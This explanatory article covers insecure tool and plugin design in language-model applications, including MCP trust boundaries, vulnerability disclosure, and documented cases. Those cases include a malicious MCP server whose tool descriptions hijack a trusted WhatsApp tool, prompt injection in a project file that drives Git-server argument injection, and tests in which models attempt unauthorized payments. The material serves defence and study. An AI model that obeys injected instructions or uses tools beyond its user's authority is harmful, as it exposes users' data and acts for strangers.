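# Insecure plugin design in language model tools, and why reports of it are often rejected or never recorded

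## How a language model uses a tool, and how a security flaw is reported

A language model on its own only produces text. When a chatbot reads someone's mail or deletes a file, it uses a separate program called a tool (or, in 2023, a plugin). Insecure plugin design means flaws in a tool's design rather than mistakes in its code. For example, a tool may accept any text as a command, or act with more authority than its user has, while working exactly as its makers intended. The name comes from the 2023 list of risks in language-model applications published by OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security. Vendors often reject reports of such flaws, and some of the flaws never reach the public catalogues that defenders rely on. This is partly because of how tool calls work and partly because of how the software industry handles reports.

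### From plugins to the Model Context Protocol

OpenAI began connecting ChatGPT to outside services in March 2023. The launch post, OpenAI's *ChatGPT plugins* (2023), explained that a model can emit text containing useful instructions, but another process has to carry them out. A plugin's developer wrote a short file describing the plugin to the model, and ChatGPT placed the documentation of every enabled plugin in the model's context, the text the model works from. The post also reported that testers acting as attackers had found ways for plugins, if released without safeguards, to send fraudulent email and perform prompt injection. In prompt injection, text from an untrusted source gets into the context and the model follows it as if the user had written it.

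Three months later, function calling gave developers the same mechanism for their own applications. As OpenAI's *Function calling and other API updates* (2023) explained, a developer describes a function in JSON Schema, a formal notation for the fields a request must have, and the model returns a structured object containing the arguments. The developer's own code then runs the function and returns the result to the model, as the programmer Simon Willison (2023) noted on the day of the release. According to a thread on OpenAI's community forum, *Plugin Store and New Chats With Plugins*, new plugin conversations ended on 19 March 2024 and existing ones on 9 April. OpenAI's help page *Plugins in ChatGPT* now uses the word "plugin" for a bundle that can hold written instructions, connected apps or both.

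With function calling, developers still had to write a separate connector for each service. In November 2024 Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, released the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard meant to replace those connectors (Anthropic, *Introducing the Model Context Protocol*, 2024). MCP has three parts. The host is the AI application, the server is the program that offers tools, and the client is a component inside the host that connects to exactly one server. MCP's introductory documentation uses the code editor Visual Studio Code as its example of a host. If a programmer connects it to an error-tracking service and to the files on the same machine, the editor creates two clients, one for a remote server and one for a local server. With the release of the current version in July 2026, Model Context Protocol (2026) reported nearly half a billion monthly downloads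 of its main development kits.

### One tool call from start to finish

Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the part of the current specification that governs tools, uses a weather service as its running example. The client requests a list of the server's tools. The server returns an entry containing a name, a one-line description and a schema with one required field, the location. The host merges the entries from all its servers into one list and passes it to the model.

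Here the data crosses its first trust boundary, a point where someone should check it because the two sides are not equally trusted. The server's author wrote the tool's description, which enters the same context as the user's own words even though the user may never read it. The specification requires clients to treat a tool's annotations (optional statements about how the tool behaves) as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. This rule is sound for the application's code but helps less with the model, which has no fully reliable way to read a sentence without being influenced by it.

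Suppose the user now asks about the weather in New York. The model writes a request containing the tool's name and the argument "New York". This request is only text and has no effect until code acts on it. A second trust boundary lies between the text and that code. Everything in the context has helped to shape the request, including any passages that strangers wrote. The host can check the request against the schema, but this only confirms that the location is a string of characters, not that the user wanted the call. Some schemas also restrict the input very little. Another example on the same page is a database tool whose main field is a string that can contain any query.

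If the host lets the request through, the client sends it to the server, which must check whether to carry it out. PortSwigger's *MCP server vulnerabilities*, a training page from a maker of security-testing software, describes an MCP server as a web API that accepts requests from any client that can send them. This third boundary is easy to overlook because people tend to think of the server as part of the assistant. If a developer leaves out the server's own checks, assuming that the assistant will have asked the user, requests from other clients can go unchecked. The server usually connects to a further system, such as a mailbox or a database, using somebody's credentials, and it matters a great deal whose they are.

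The tool's result then returns to the host, which adds it to the conversation for the model to use. This is the fourth boundary. In the example, the result is a line of text giving 72°F and partly cloudy skies. A weather report is harmless enough, but a tool that reads mail returns whatever the sender typed, and a browsing tool returns whatever the owner of a web page put there. OpenAI's 2023 function-calling post warned of this and pointed to a working demonstration in which untrusted data from a tool's output led the model to take unintended actions. After reading a result, the model may answer the user or write another request, which starts the sequence again. Text from one tool can therefore determine what a second tool does.

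Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) states that a server should not be able to read the whole conversation or see into other servers, and that the host enforces this separation. The host can withhold one server's data from another, but the model's context still contains every server's descriptions and results, which the model uses to choose the next call.

In technical standards, "must" marks a requirement and "should" marks a recommendation that a developer may set aside for good reason. Under the security considerations in the Model Context Protocol specification, servers must validate inputs, control access, limit the rate of calls and sanitise outputs. Clients should ask for confirmation of sensitive operations, show the user a tool's inputs before sending them, and validate results before the model sees them. The requirements in that list therefore fall on servers. A careless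 developer may neglect them and a hostile one will, yet the client, which sits between the server and the user, has mostly recommendations to follow.

### Where a person can approve the call

A human check fits naturally between the model's request and its execution. In 2023, OpenAI advised developers to add a confirmation step before actions with real-world impact, such as sending an email or making a purchase. The MCP specification also recommends, but does not require, that a person be able to refuse a tool call.

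Many developers have not added an approval step. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi, 2026) examined 1,723 applications with public code on GitHub, using a language model checked against hand-labelled samples to classify their controls. Only 37.2% waited for the user's approval before running a tool. 77.2% let users switch servers or tools on and off in advance, but an enabled tool then runs without further questions unless the application also has an approval step. One application in five had neither control. Of two chat programs the paper compares, ChatMCP shows a dialog that stays open until the user allows or cancels the call, while NextChat passes the model's request straight to the tool and writes a line in a log.

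These figures give a hobbyist's program the same weight as one with a million users. About three in ten of the applications were developer tools or infrastructure, where a pop-up question might make little sense. Large commercial products can work quite differently. According to OpenAI's *Plugin UI changelog*, since June 2026 ChatGPT users have been able to choose whether connected apps ask for permission always, before any change, or only before important changes. OpenAI applies the option "Allow low-risk actions" unless another setting overrides it, so a person or a system has to judge which actions are low-risk.

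In the July 2026 version of MCP, the server can also request input from the user by returning a notice instead of a result. The client then repeats the call with the user's answer attached. In the Model Context Protocol announcement, Inian Parameshwaran, head of product at the database company Supabase, welcomed this as a way for the company's tools to confirm with the user before running a query that would delete data.

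The risk of running a tool without approval depends on what the tool can do. A tool that only reads can expose private data to the model, but only a tool that acts can send the data elsewhere or destroy it. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, sorted 177,436 publicly listed MCP tools by whether they read data, analyse it or change something outside the model. Tools that change things made up 36% of the collection, but their share of downloads rose from 27% in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026, mainly because of general-purpose tools that operate a browser or a whole computer.

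The second figure is uncertain because Stein could match downloads to about a fifth of the servers, and a download records an installation, not a call. The data may therefore reflect what developers were trying out more than what companies run every day. Even so, tools that can do damage are clearly overrepresented among those people install most.

### One security report from start to finish

Suppose a researcher connects an MCP mail server to an assistant and notices that the server's tool can forward messages from mailboxes the user has no right to open. The code runs as written, but the researcher wants somebody to fix the problem.

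Someone who finds a flaw must first work out whom to tell. Responsibility might lie with the server's author, the company behind the host application, the model's developer or the protocol's maintainers, and each can plausibly say that it lies with one of the others. A report can fail at this stage because every recipient sincerely believes that someone else should handle it.

A researcher who decides to report the flaw to the server's author then has to find a way to do so. Larger vendors publish a disclosure policy, which sets out how to report a flaw, which products and kinds of flaw are in scope, and when the finder may make the flaw public. Some also run a bug bounty, which pays finders for reports the vendor accepts. A small open-source project may have only a public list of issues, where attackers can read the report too. Other projects have a private address that nobody reads, so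 the author never sees the report.

A report that reaches a reader goes to triage, the first review, which decides whether it is valid, in scope and urgent. The reviewer may work for the vendor or for a company that runs bounty programmes for vendors. The reviewer tries to reproduce the behaviour, looks for earlier reports of the same thing and compares the claim with the policy. Most of the ways a report can drop out of the process occur at this stage, where the reviewer can close it as a duplicate, as impossible to reproduce, as out of scope or as intended behaviour. Closing a duplicate does little harm, since the flaw is already in somebody's queue. Reports of design flaws are especially vulnerable to being closed as "intended behaviour", because the reviewer compares what the software does with what its makers wanted it to do, and in a design flaw the two match.

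Reviewers usually give a flaw a score for severity. The most common scale, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, runs from 0 to 10 and covers factors such as the access an attacker needs, whether a user has to do something first, and the harm to the secrecy, integrity and availability of data. A low score can leave a report waiting behind many others, though it does not close the report.

The finder customarily keeps the flaw private while the vendor works on a fix, often for about 90 days, a period that Google's Project Zero team did much to make standard. An ordinary bug may take a few lines of code to fix, but our mail tool needs a new way of deciding whose authority it uses, and that could break the set-ups of people who depend on the old one. The tool's author may make the change, add a warning to the documentation, or do nothing until the finder loses patience and publishes the flaw.

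A fix may leave no public record. The author should publish an advisory, a notice that describes the flaw, its severity and the versions that fix it, but may instead include the fix in a routine release without mentioning it. Even a flaw with an advisory may not get a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) identifier, a public label made up of a year and a serial number that lets everyone refer to the same flaw by the same name. Organisations called CVE Numbering Authorities assign the identifiers, each within its own field, and many large software companies are the authority for their own products. If such a company rejects a report at triage, it is also the first to decide whether the flaw gets an identifier. The finder can take the dispute to a higher level of the CVE Program, but must know that the procedure exists and have the persistence to follow it.

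The published record normally carries a label from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue of types of software weakness. These labels let analysts count flaws of the same type across many products. Flaws in hosted services often get no record. When the vendor repairs a remote server, the fix reaches all users at once and they have nothing to install.

A missing CVE or advisory matters for a local server because security scanners compare the software on a machine with databases of these records and raise an alert when a version matches. If the mail tool's developer fixed the flaw quietly, or a reviewer closed the report as intended behaviour, the databases have no entry for it, and scans won't alert a company that is still running the flawed version.

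## What counts as insecure plugin design

A reviewer who closes a report as "intended behaviour" is assuming a definition of a design flaw, usually without stating it. The obvious source for a definition is the OWASP (2023) list of ten threats to language-model applications, which named insecure plugin design and put it at number seven (LLM07). OWASP assembled a team of nearly 500 experts, whose members wrote up 43 threats and cut them to ten over several rounds of voting.

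### The text of LLM07

OWASP's *LLM07* starts with the input a plugin accepts. To save space in the model's limited context, a developer may let the model send free text instead of separate, typed fields, and then never check that text. Anyone who can influence the text can build a malicious request. At worst, this leads to remote code execution, in which the attacker runs their own programs on the machine behind the plugin.

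The definition also covers access control, which often determines how much damage an attack can do. If a plugin accepts whatever other plugins send without checking it, and treats every input as if it came from the user, a malicious request can steal data or gain privileges that its sender never had.

An early wording of the entry also stated that the application has no control over a plugin's execution. In October 2023 OWASP softened this to "may have no control", especially where another party hosts the model. The change affects how to assign fault, because an application that controls execution can stop a bad call before it reaches the tool. The tool's author is then not the only person who could have prevented the harm.

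OWASP gives five common examples:

- A plugin takes all its parameters in one text field, which leaves its code no easy way to check a date as a date or a name as a name.
- A plugin accepts a configuration string that can override its entire settings. In OWASP's scenario, a plugin that searches a document store accepts the details of the connection as text, and an attacker edits them to reach somebody else's store.
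- A plugin accepts raw SQL (the usual language for database queries) or other code where a few named parameters would do.
- A plugin checks who the user is, but not whether that user may use this particular plugin.
- A plugin treats everything the model produces as the user's own words and acts on it without further authorisation.

The fourth example depends on a distinction that *Avoiding the Top 10 Software Security Design Flaws* (Arce, Clark-Fisher and colleagues, 2014) illustrates with a cash machine. The card and PIN establish who the customer is, but the bank still has to decide how much that customer may withdraw today.

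Most of the entry's seven remedies directly address these examples. They include typed parameters with range checks, minimal privileges, and authorisation that reflects which plugin makes the request. The entry also recommends manual confirmation of any action by a sensitive plugin, which causes problems later because other documents make someone else responsible for that confirmation.

LLM07 is about writing plugins. OWASP covers the use of other people's plugins in LLM05, its entry on supply chains, which refers to LLM07 for a list of things to test. If a company installs a badly designed mail tool, the author's design therefore falls under LLM07 and the company's use of it under LLM05.

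### A working test

LLM07 does not explain how to tell a design flaw from a coding mistake, and several of its examples could be either. For instance, a developer may have left out validation on purpose, or may have planned it and forgotten. OWASP had already made this distinction in its better-known list for web applications. *A04:2021* (2021) states that a secure design can still have implementation defects, but that even a perfect implementation cannot fix an insecure design, because nobody created the controls it needed. Arce and colleagues likewise use "bug" for an implementation problem and "flaw" for one that stems from a mistake or oversight in the design, even if it shows up in the code.

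From this comes a working test. Suppose that every line of code did what its author intended. Would the harm remain?

One of LLM07's scenarios illustrates the test. A weather plugin fetches forecasts from whatever web address the request supplies. If a malicious user supplies the address of their own site, text from that site enters the model's context. The plugin is working as its author intended, so better coding would not solve the problem. The author has to redesign the plugin, for instance by hard-coding the address and accepting only a city name.

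The test only works if the author is honest, because a criminal's code also does what its author intended. Harm also has to be defined more narrowly, as an action that the person entitled to decide did not ask for and would not have allowed. A tool for deleting files destroys data every time it works, but this is not harm when the owner of the files asked for it.

Even with these corrections, the test only helps reviewers locate a defect, not decide whether one exists. That depends on what someone had authorised, and reviewers can disagree about the authorisation even when they agree on every fact about the code.

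### Neighbouring problems

In principle, implementation bugs are the easiest problems to distinguish from design flaws. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (He, Patel and Wang, 2026) describes one such bug in Anthropic's own MCP server for Git, a program that tracks versions of code. The server's design correctly lets an operator confine it to a single repository. Before a release in December 2025, however, the code did not check paths properly against that limit, so a request could reach other repositories.

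He and colleagues also assigned root causes to 24 recorded MCP vulnerabilities. They found insufficient input checking in 18, inadequate access control in four and gaps in the protocol in three, which adds up to 25 because the categories overlap. The paper suggests that gaps in the specification allowed unsafe defaults, which then appeared as missing checks in particular programs. If that is right, some flaws in the public record that look like bugs began as design decisions, although we can't tell how many from 24 cases.

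Prompt injection is an attack on the model, and it can do harm without any tool. In one of OWASP's examples, a job applicant hides an instruction in a résumé, and the recruiter receives a model-generated summary that describes the candidate as excellent. Insecure plugin design can also be exploited without prompt injection, as when a user types the address of a hostile site into a request for the weather.

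Unsafe handling of model output, LLM02 in the same list, means an application passes the model's text to another component without checking it. For example, a web page might display a reply containing code, which the reader's browser then runs. LLM02 can be hard to separate from LLM07. OWASP illustrates LLM02 with a chat feature that turns users' requests into SQL and can delete every table in a database, and its examples of LLM07 include plugins that accept raw SQL. Under LLM02 the fault lies with the application that forwards the query, and under LLM07 it lies with the tool that accepts it.

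With excessive agency (LLM08), the tool may be well made but wrong for the job. For example, a developer wants an assistant to read documents and picks a third-party plugin that can also modify and delete them. OWASP traces the problem to too much functionality, too many permissions or too much autonomy. But LLM08 also includes a plugin that fetches the current user's documents through an account that can open everyone's. That is a flaw in how the plugin was built, and it would fit equally well under LLM07. Such overlaps are relevant to LLM07's disappearance from OWASP's later lists, which a later section describes.

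A malicious tool does harm because its author wants it to. OWASP's example is a flight-search plugin that produces fake links and leads travellers to a scam. An outsider may find it hard to tell malice from carelessness. In *LLM Platform Security*, Iqbal, Kohno and Roesner (2023) examined 268 ChatGPT plugins and found many that could have attacked users or the platform. They warned that the cause might be bugs, poor practice or poorly defined interfaces rather than bad intent. The distinction still matters because a plugin store should remove a fraudulent tool but can ask an honest author to redesign a weak one.

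### A shell tool that runs any command

A shell tool passes the model's text to the operating system's command line, so the model can do anything the user could do by typing commands there. The tool can still cause harm when its code has no bugs, because it is meant to run any command. This raises the question of whether every shell tool should count as a design flaw.

mcp-server-for-powershell's *Security Policy*, written for a tool that runs commands in Microsoft's PowerShell, answers no. It describes the ability to execute system commands as "a feature, not a bug" and treats a destructive command from the model as a limitation of the model. The project would still accept a report that a command had escaped a restricted mode, that the server had run something other than what the model requested, or that it had let in network connections without the configured authentication. For everything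 else the policy relies on the user, who should run the tool in a container and choose a client that asks for confirmation.

A very similar tool received the opposite verdict in August 2026. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-55580* (2026), an entry in a public database of open-source vulnerabilities, mcp-shell could restrict commands, but only if the user set a particular variable. The project's installation instructions left that variable out, so anyone who followed them got a server that allowed every command. The flaw received a CVE identifier, a severity score of 8.6 out of 10 and the CWE label for operating system command injection.

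Both tools could run anything the model asked for. The main difference is that mcp-shell's developers promised it would run commands "securely, auditably, and on demand". Judging tools by such promises makes some sense, because people rely on them when deciding what to install, but it also means developers can avoid a CVE by promising less. Moreover, a user who understands that a tool runs commands may not realise that a stranger's web page can supply them.

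A second flaw in mcp-shell is hard to classify with this test. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-55581 Detail* (2026), from the US government's vulnerability database, the version packaged for containers did restrict commands to an approved list. But it checked only the first word of each command, and the default list included a shell, which is a program that runs other programs. The weak check looks like a bug, since the author plainly meant to restrict commands. But putting a shell on the list was a decision, and that part of the code worked as intended. The record has labels for command injection, an overly permissive list and an insecure default.

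OWASP's general advice would settle few of these disputes. It recommends replacing an open-ended tool with a narrow one, such as a tool that only writes files, and *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* (2025) repeats this advice with the qualifier "where possible". A narrow tool is nearly always possible for a chatbot that answers questions about holiday entitlement, but a programming assistant has to build and test software with whatever commands the project needs. The same shell tool can be a serious mistake in the chatbot and a reasonable choice in the programming assistant, so a reviewer needs to know about the product as well as the tool.

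### An email tool that sends without asking

In OWASP's main scenario for excessive agency, a personal assistant summarises incoming mail, and the plugin it uses can also send messages. A malicious email leads the model to send spam from the user's account. OWASP says the developer could prevent this by using a plugin that only reads mail, logging in to the mail service with read-only permission, or making the user review each draft and press "send".

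A summariser that can send mail is clearly insecure, because it doesn't need that ability. A tool that people install to send mail is harder to judge. It has to be able to send, so the complaint must be that it sends without the user's approval, and it is unclear who is responsible for asking for that approval. Under LLM07, the plugin's author is responsible, because manual confirmation is one of the listed remedies. The MCP specification recommends that a person be able to refuse a call, which in practice usually means a dialog in the host application.

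The developer of a mail server can fairly say that the server reaches the user only through the host and cannot see whether anybody clicked "allow". But the survey of open-source MCP applications found that many hosts never ask for permission. *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), guidance from the US National Security Agency, adds that a server the user has already accepted can often change what it does, or which data it reaches, without a new request for consent.

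An MCP server can request the user's input itself, which weakens the argument that only the host can ask for confirmation. If a mail tool neither asks the user to confirm a message nor warns that it relies on the host to do so, that is a flaw its author could fix. A reviewer can still reasonably send such a report to the host's maker, because a fix there would protect users of every other tool too.

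### A safe tool beside a hostile one

The NSA guidance describes an experiment in which researchers connected a malicious MCP server to the same client as a trusted third-party tool for WhatsApp. The malicious server's tool description influenced how the client used the WhatsApp tool, and the client exposed the user's messages without notice or approval. To make detection harder, the malicious server showed a harmless description at installation and switched to the hostile one after its second use.

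The WhatsApp tool passes the test when a reviewer examines it alone. The hostile server falls outside the definition because its author meant to do harm. The client worked as its developers intended, giving one model the descriptions of all connected tools. A reviewer who looks at one component at a time could therefore reject, in good faith, reports about both the WhatsApp tool and the client.

If the reviewer applies the test to the assistant as a whole, the harm still occurs when every honest component works as intended, so there is a design flaw in how the system combines its tools. *Exposed by Design* (2026), a large measurement study of MCP servers, lists ten kinds of vulnerability and separates servers that pass arguments unsafely to other systems from risks that emerge only when people combine tools. LLM07 covers the problem in part by mentioning the failure to track authorisation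 across plugins, but the author of one tool can hardly foresee everything that users will install beside it.

Some vendors also consider threats from other servers. HashiCorp's *Security model for Vault MCP server* is for a tool that connects to Vault, the company's product for storing passwords and keys. It covers malicious servers that override a trusted server's tools and servers that change their tools after approval, but it excludes weaknesses in the underlying AI model. This scope is sensible because a tool's author can warn users about other servers but cannot retrain the model.

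### A flaw that only prompt injection can reach

Some tools are safe only while every request the model makes is one its user wants. In LLM07's last scenario, an attacker plants text that the model reads and follows. The model then uses a code-management plugin to transfer ownership of the user's repositories, locking the user out. OWASP treats this as a flaw in the plugin, which had no input validation and weak access control.

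LangChain, a company that makes open-source frameworks for building language model applications, takes a narrower view. Under its current disclosure policy, prompt injection is in scope only when it is used to exploit "an actual vulnerability in a framework's code". Running a developer's own code or integrations as designed counts as expected behaviour.

The Git server would qualify under a rule like this because, as He and colleagues note, an attacker could use prompt injection to influence the arguments of another of its tools, which passed them unchecked into a command. A mail tool that correctly sends whatever the model requests would not qualify, however easily a stranger could influence those requests. LangChain's rule therefore covers prompt injection combined with a bug, but not prompt injection combined with poor design. This is easier to defend for a framework, whose makers do not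 choose the tools in the finished product, than for a company that sells a complete assistant.

Two reviewers can apply the working test correctly here and reach different conclusions, because a model has no lines of code that state what it should do. One reviewer looks only at the tool, finds that it worked as intended, and concludes that its design allowed the harm. The other also considers the model, notes that its makers intended it to serve the user and not a stranger, and concludes that the model failed and the tool is fine.

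There is more reason to place the flaw in the tool than in the model here, because so little can be guaranteed about how models behave. OWASP wrote in 2023 that no foolproof prevention exists within the model, and advised developers to treat it as an untrusted user. By that standard, a tool whose safety depends on the model refusing a bad request lacks a control, just as a bank would if it relied on its customers to reject forged cheques. That advice does not settle who should add the control, which is the subject of much of the argument over rejected reports examined in a later section.

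### Whose intention counts

A reviewer can't judge whether software works as intended without some record of what it is meant to do. The security policy of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) refers to a list of behaviours that are intentional and do not count as vulnerabilities. The policy's treatment of servers that run on the user's own machine is central to a dispute described later. Under the policy, if a problem is a design flaw in the specification and not a fault in one program, the maintainers take it to the people responsible for the specification. A written list makes decisions more predictable, but it also lets a project settle in advance, and in its own favour, questions that an outside researcher might want to reopen.

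Developers of small tools rarely write anything so explicit, and the protocol does not supply the details for them. The MCP specification requires servers to validate inputs and control access, but it leaves each developer to decide which inputs are valid and who should have access. Two reviewers could both hold a mail tool to those requirements and still disagree about whether it may forward a message that its user never saw. The NSA guidance calls MCP's original design "flexible and underspecified". An Internet-Draft from June 2026, a working document submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, states that the specification contains no normative security requirements, meaning none that bind a developer. That claim is too strong, given the requirements on inputs and access.

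## Flaws within a single tool: what it accepts and whose authority it uses

A developer's choices about inputs and access can make a tool unsafe even when it is the only one connected. The tool may accept too much, such as free text where a date or a customer number would do. It may also act with the wrong authority, such as by using an administrator's account to answer a trainee's question. If a tool has both flaws, a stranger who can influence its input may be able to do whatever the administrator could.

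### Arguments that end up on a command line

Free text is most dangerous when a tool passes it to a program that interprets it, such as a database that interprets SQL, a shell that interprets commands or a file system that interprets paths. A few extra characters can then turn a harmless value into an instruction. One such flaw, in an SQLite database server that Anthropic published, led to a dispute described in a later section. Anthropic's MCP server for Git had flaws involving both paths and commands, and their history is unusually well documented.

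CVE-2025-68145 covers the Git server's failure to stay within its one permitted repository. *How We Found Code Execution in Anthropic’s Official Git MCP Server*, by Cyata, the security company that found the flaws, reproduces the code. Every tool call included a path, and the server opened the repository at that path without comparing it with the operator's setting. The server's tool for creating repositories also accepted any directory the server could reach. An attacker could turn a folder of private keys into a repository and then read its files with the server's other tools.

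CVE-2025-68144 was a flaw in a tool that compares versions of a project. The tool needed the name of a version, but it passed whatever text it received to Git's command line. Git interprets text that starts with a hyphen as an option, and one of its options writes the output to a file. An attacker could supply that option in place of a version and overwrite files elsewhere on the machine. The CVE record (MITRE, 2025) scores the flaw at 6.3 out of 10.

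He et al. include this flaw in their set of 24 recorded vulnerabilities, rate it critical, and describe it as shell command injection. They advise developers not to use a shell in such tools. That is good advice, but it would not have prevented the flaw described in the CVE record, because Git, not the shell, interprets the option.

The maintainers fixed the path check by making the server follow any links to find the real locations of the permitted and requested repositories. According to GitLab's *CVE-2025-68145* (2025), the server now refuses the call unless the requested path lies inside the permitted repository. For the comparison tool, the server rejects any value that starts with a hyphen and has Git confirm that any other value refers to a real version. MITRE's record gives 2025.12.17 as the first safe release, but GitLab's *CVE-2025-68144* (2025), updated two days later, gives 2025.12.18.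 A scanner that relies on MITRE's record could therefore miss a vulnerable copy.

The maintainers removed the tool for creating repositories. GitLab notes in a separate advisory that the server is only meant to work on existing repositories. The tool had a design flaw by the working test in the previous section, because it created repositories wherever the request specified, as its author intended. Removing a function is the most reliable repair, but it only works when nobody needs the function.

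Cyata first reported the unchecked path and the repository-creating tool on 24 June 2025, through the bug bounty company HackerOne. The next day a reviewer marked the report "informative", a label for reports that need no immediate fix. Cyata's researchers kept looking for more serious consequences, and on 6 July they reported the flaw in the comparison tool and a way to run code. Anthropic reopened the case later that month and accepted it in September. The last fixes and three CVE identifiers followed on 17 December, 176 days after the first report. The unchecked path, the same flaw Cyata had reported in June, now has a severity score of 8.1 in GitLab's database. The reviewers seem to have changed their minds because Cyata had shown how much an attacker could do with it.

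### How prompt injection widens access

These flaws matter because the model writes the requests to the Git server after reading text by other people. If only the programmer could send requests, the flaws would do little harm, because programmers can already overwrite their own files. Suppose a programmer asks an assistant to explain an unfamiliar project, and an attacker has put instructions for the model in the project's introductory file. The model follows them and requests a comparison of versions, using arguments the attacker chose. The server carries out the request with the programmer's rights over the files on the machine, so the attacker needs neither a password nor a connection to the machine.

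Cyata points out that using this attack to read a private file only brings the file into the model's context, so the attacker needs another way to get it out. Running code required a second tool that could write files, though Cyata found that most set-ups had one. Baruch Weizman, the company's chief technology officer, told SiliconANGLE (2026) that tools which look safe in isolation can become dangerous once an attacker controls the model's inputs. Cyata sells a product for controlling AI agents and so has an interest in such warnings, but the CVE records confirm the underlying flaws.

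### What typed parameters and allowlists leave unsolved

A typed parameter accepts only one kind of value, such as a whole number or a date. This prevents many injections, since a number field can't hold a command. But the type restricts only the form of a value. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) gives the example of an assistant that can change which bank account receives a shop's takings. An attacker's account number has the same form as the shop's, so the parameter would accept either.

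Mellafe Zuvic examined three frameworks for building assistants: LangChain with LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the payment company Stripe's Agent Toolkit. By default, all three limit which tools a model can request, but none checks whether anyone authorised the values in a request. In a test with a simulated shop, LangChain's default code carried out a request to redirect the shop's money to an attacker. Mellafe Zuvic does not call this a vulnerability in the frameworks, because their documented design makes the developer responsible for adding the check.

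A developer who skips the check is relying on the model to refuse. A companion test of 27 models disguised an injected request as a necessary part of the user's task. The cheaper models, which companies are more likely to use for large volumes of work, attempted the unauthorised action in 60% of trials on average, compared with 19% for the flagship models. Individual models varied widely, and at least one flagship model never made the attempt. Still, few businesses would accept even the 19% rate if the action were a fraudulent payment.

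The usual fix is an allowlist, which names the permitted values and rejects everything else. Mellafe Zuvic built a checker called ScopeGate that compares each request with a list the operator wrote in advance and also limits the amount of money. It blocked the request to redirect the shop's takings and 48 prepared attempts to get round the list. It also blocked all 29 unauthorised requests from an attacking model that received the reason for each refusal and could try again. An early version refused any amount greater than the limit, but it let through the special value "not a number" because that value is not greater than anything.

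One researcher ran these tests on his own software with simulated payments, and they can't show that nobody will find a way past it. The model must also be unable to change the list, or injected text could get it to add the attacker's account before requesting the payment. Writing the list is easy for a shop with one bank account, but nobody can name in advance every person a salesperson may need to email. An allowlist also doesn't block actions that nobody asked for but whose values are permitted, such as a refund to a real customer for an amount below the limit.

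### The confused deputy

A tool can check its inputs carefully and still do harm by using the wrong authority. This is known as the confused deputy problem. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The deputy was a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the computer can run. It kept usage statistics in a system folder, so the company gave it permission to write to any file there. Users could also choose a file for the compiler's debugging notes. One user named the billing file, which was in the same folder, and the compiler wrote the notes over the billing records.

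Hardy argues that the code was correct when its author wrote it and became wrong when the company gave the compiler the extra permission. The compiler then had authority from two sources, the company and the user, and no way to specify which it was using for each file. Hardy's remedy was a capability, a reference that identifies a file and carries the permission to use it. The user would have had to supply a capability for the billing file, which only a user who already had access to that file could do.

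The model's request to a tool usually contains only names, such as the name of a mailbox or a table, and the tool supplies the permission from whatever credentials it holds. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) defines the resulting problem, called the confused deputy, as an action in which an assistant uses a resource that it is permitted to use but the user it acts for is not. For example, an employee who is not allowed to open the personnel database asks for everyone's salary, and an assistant that can open it answers. This can happen even if the employee means no harm.

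This definition compares the assistant's rights with those of its user. In a prompt injection, however, the request comes from a stranger, who may have fewer rights than either. A tool that never exceeds its user's permissions can still be a confused deputy for the stranger.

### A helpdesk tool with 10,000 customer records

An example with invented numbers shows how much the choice of authority matters. A company has 10,000 customers, and each helpdesk worker looks after 40 of them. The workers use an assistant with a tool that searches the customer database. An attacker, who is one of the customers, opens a ticket containing an instruction for the assistant to fetch every customer's record. When the worker responsible asks for a summary of the ticket, the model reads the instruction and requests the search.

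Suppose first that the tool logs in through a service account, which belongs to a program rather than a person. The company gave this account access to every record so that the tool would work for all staff. The search returns 10,000 records. The database is working correctly, because the account has permission to read them all.

Now suppose the tool uses the worker's own permissions instead. The database returns only the records this worker may see, so the same request exposes 40 records. This repair reduces the exposure by 99.6%, although the model is still just as easy to deceive.

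The worker's permissions still expose the records of 39 other people, though the attacker was entitled to one record at most. If a supervisor with access to all customers views the same ticket, the number of exposed records goes back up to 10,000. A tool that accepted no search text and could fetch only the record of the customer who filed the ticket would expose one record no matter who was using it. But a worker couldn't use it to compare two customers' bills, and developers often give tools broad access for reasons like this.

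All these figures count records that reach the model's context. Whether the attacker receives them depends on what the assistant can do next, such as whether it can answer a ticket before the worker has read the reply. If the service account could also change records, the attacker could do damage without receiving a reply. Read-only access would prevent such changes, as with the mail summariser. OWASP recommends running each tool with the permissions of the user it serves, and enforcing permissions in the database or other system behind the tool rather than letting the model decide what is allowed.

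Some systems can be reached only through a service account, so per-user permissions are not always possible. For these systems, *A Gateway Architecture for Enterprise MCP Authentication* (2026) proposes a gateway between the assistant and the tools. The gateway attaches the account's credential to a request only after confirming who the user is and that they may use the account. In the example, this would keep out the warehouse staff, but one injected request through anyone on the helpdesk could still expose all 10,000 records.

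### Tools that answer any caller

A tool can apply a user's permissions only if it can identify the caller, and many tools were never built to do this. The ChatGPT plugin store, which closed in April 2024, provides some early evidence. *Exploring ChatGPT App Ecosystem* (Yan, Wan and colleagues, 2024) examined all 1,038 plugins in the store. Every plugin had a configuration file containing its service's address and authentication settings, which OpenAI did not want users to see. The researchers looked for these files in the standard location on developers' websites and opened 368 of them.

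The researchers then sent requests straight to the plugins' services without going through ChatGPT, and 173 plugins returned valid data. That was a sixth of the whole store and about half of the plugins they could test this way. Of the 173, 141 had no authentication beyond the user's ChatGPT login. Another 24 were supposed to require authentication but returned data without it, and the other eight returned data once the researchers included an access token from the exposed file.

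The total of 173 may overstate the number of flawed plugins. Yan and colleagues counted any response that contained meaningful data, private or not, so the 141 could include a plugin that gave anyone a weather forecast. The 32 plugins whose authentication failed are better evidence of a flaw, because their developers evidently meant to restrict access.

The researchers reported all their findings to OpenAI through the bug bounty company Bugcrowd. OpenAI's security team acknowledged them but said the problems were outside its scope. When the researchers repeated their requests on the store's last day, about a third of the services no longer responded to outsiders, but five of the eight leaked tokens still worked.

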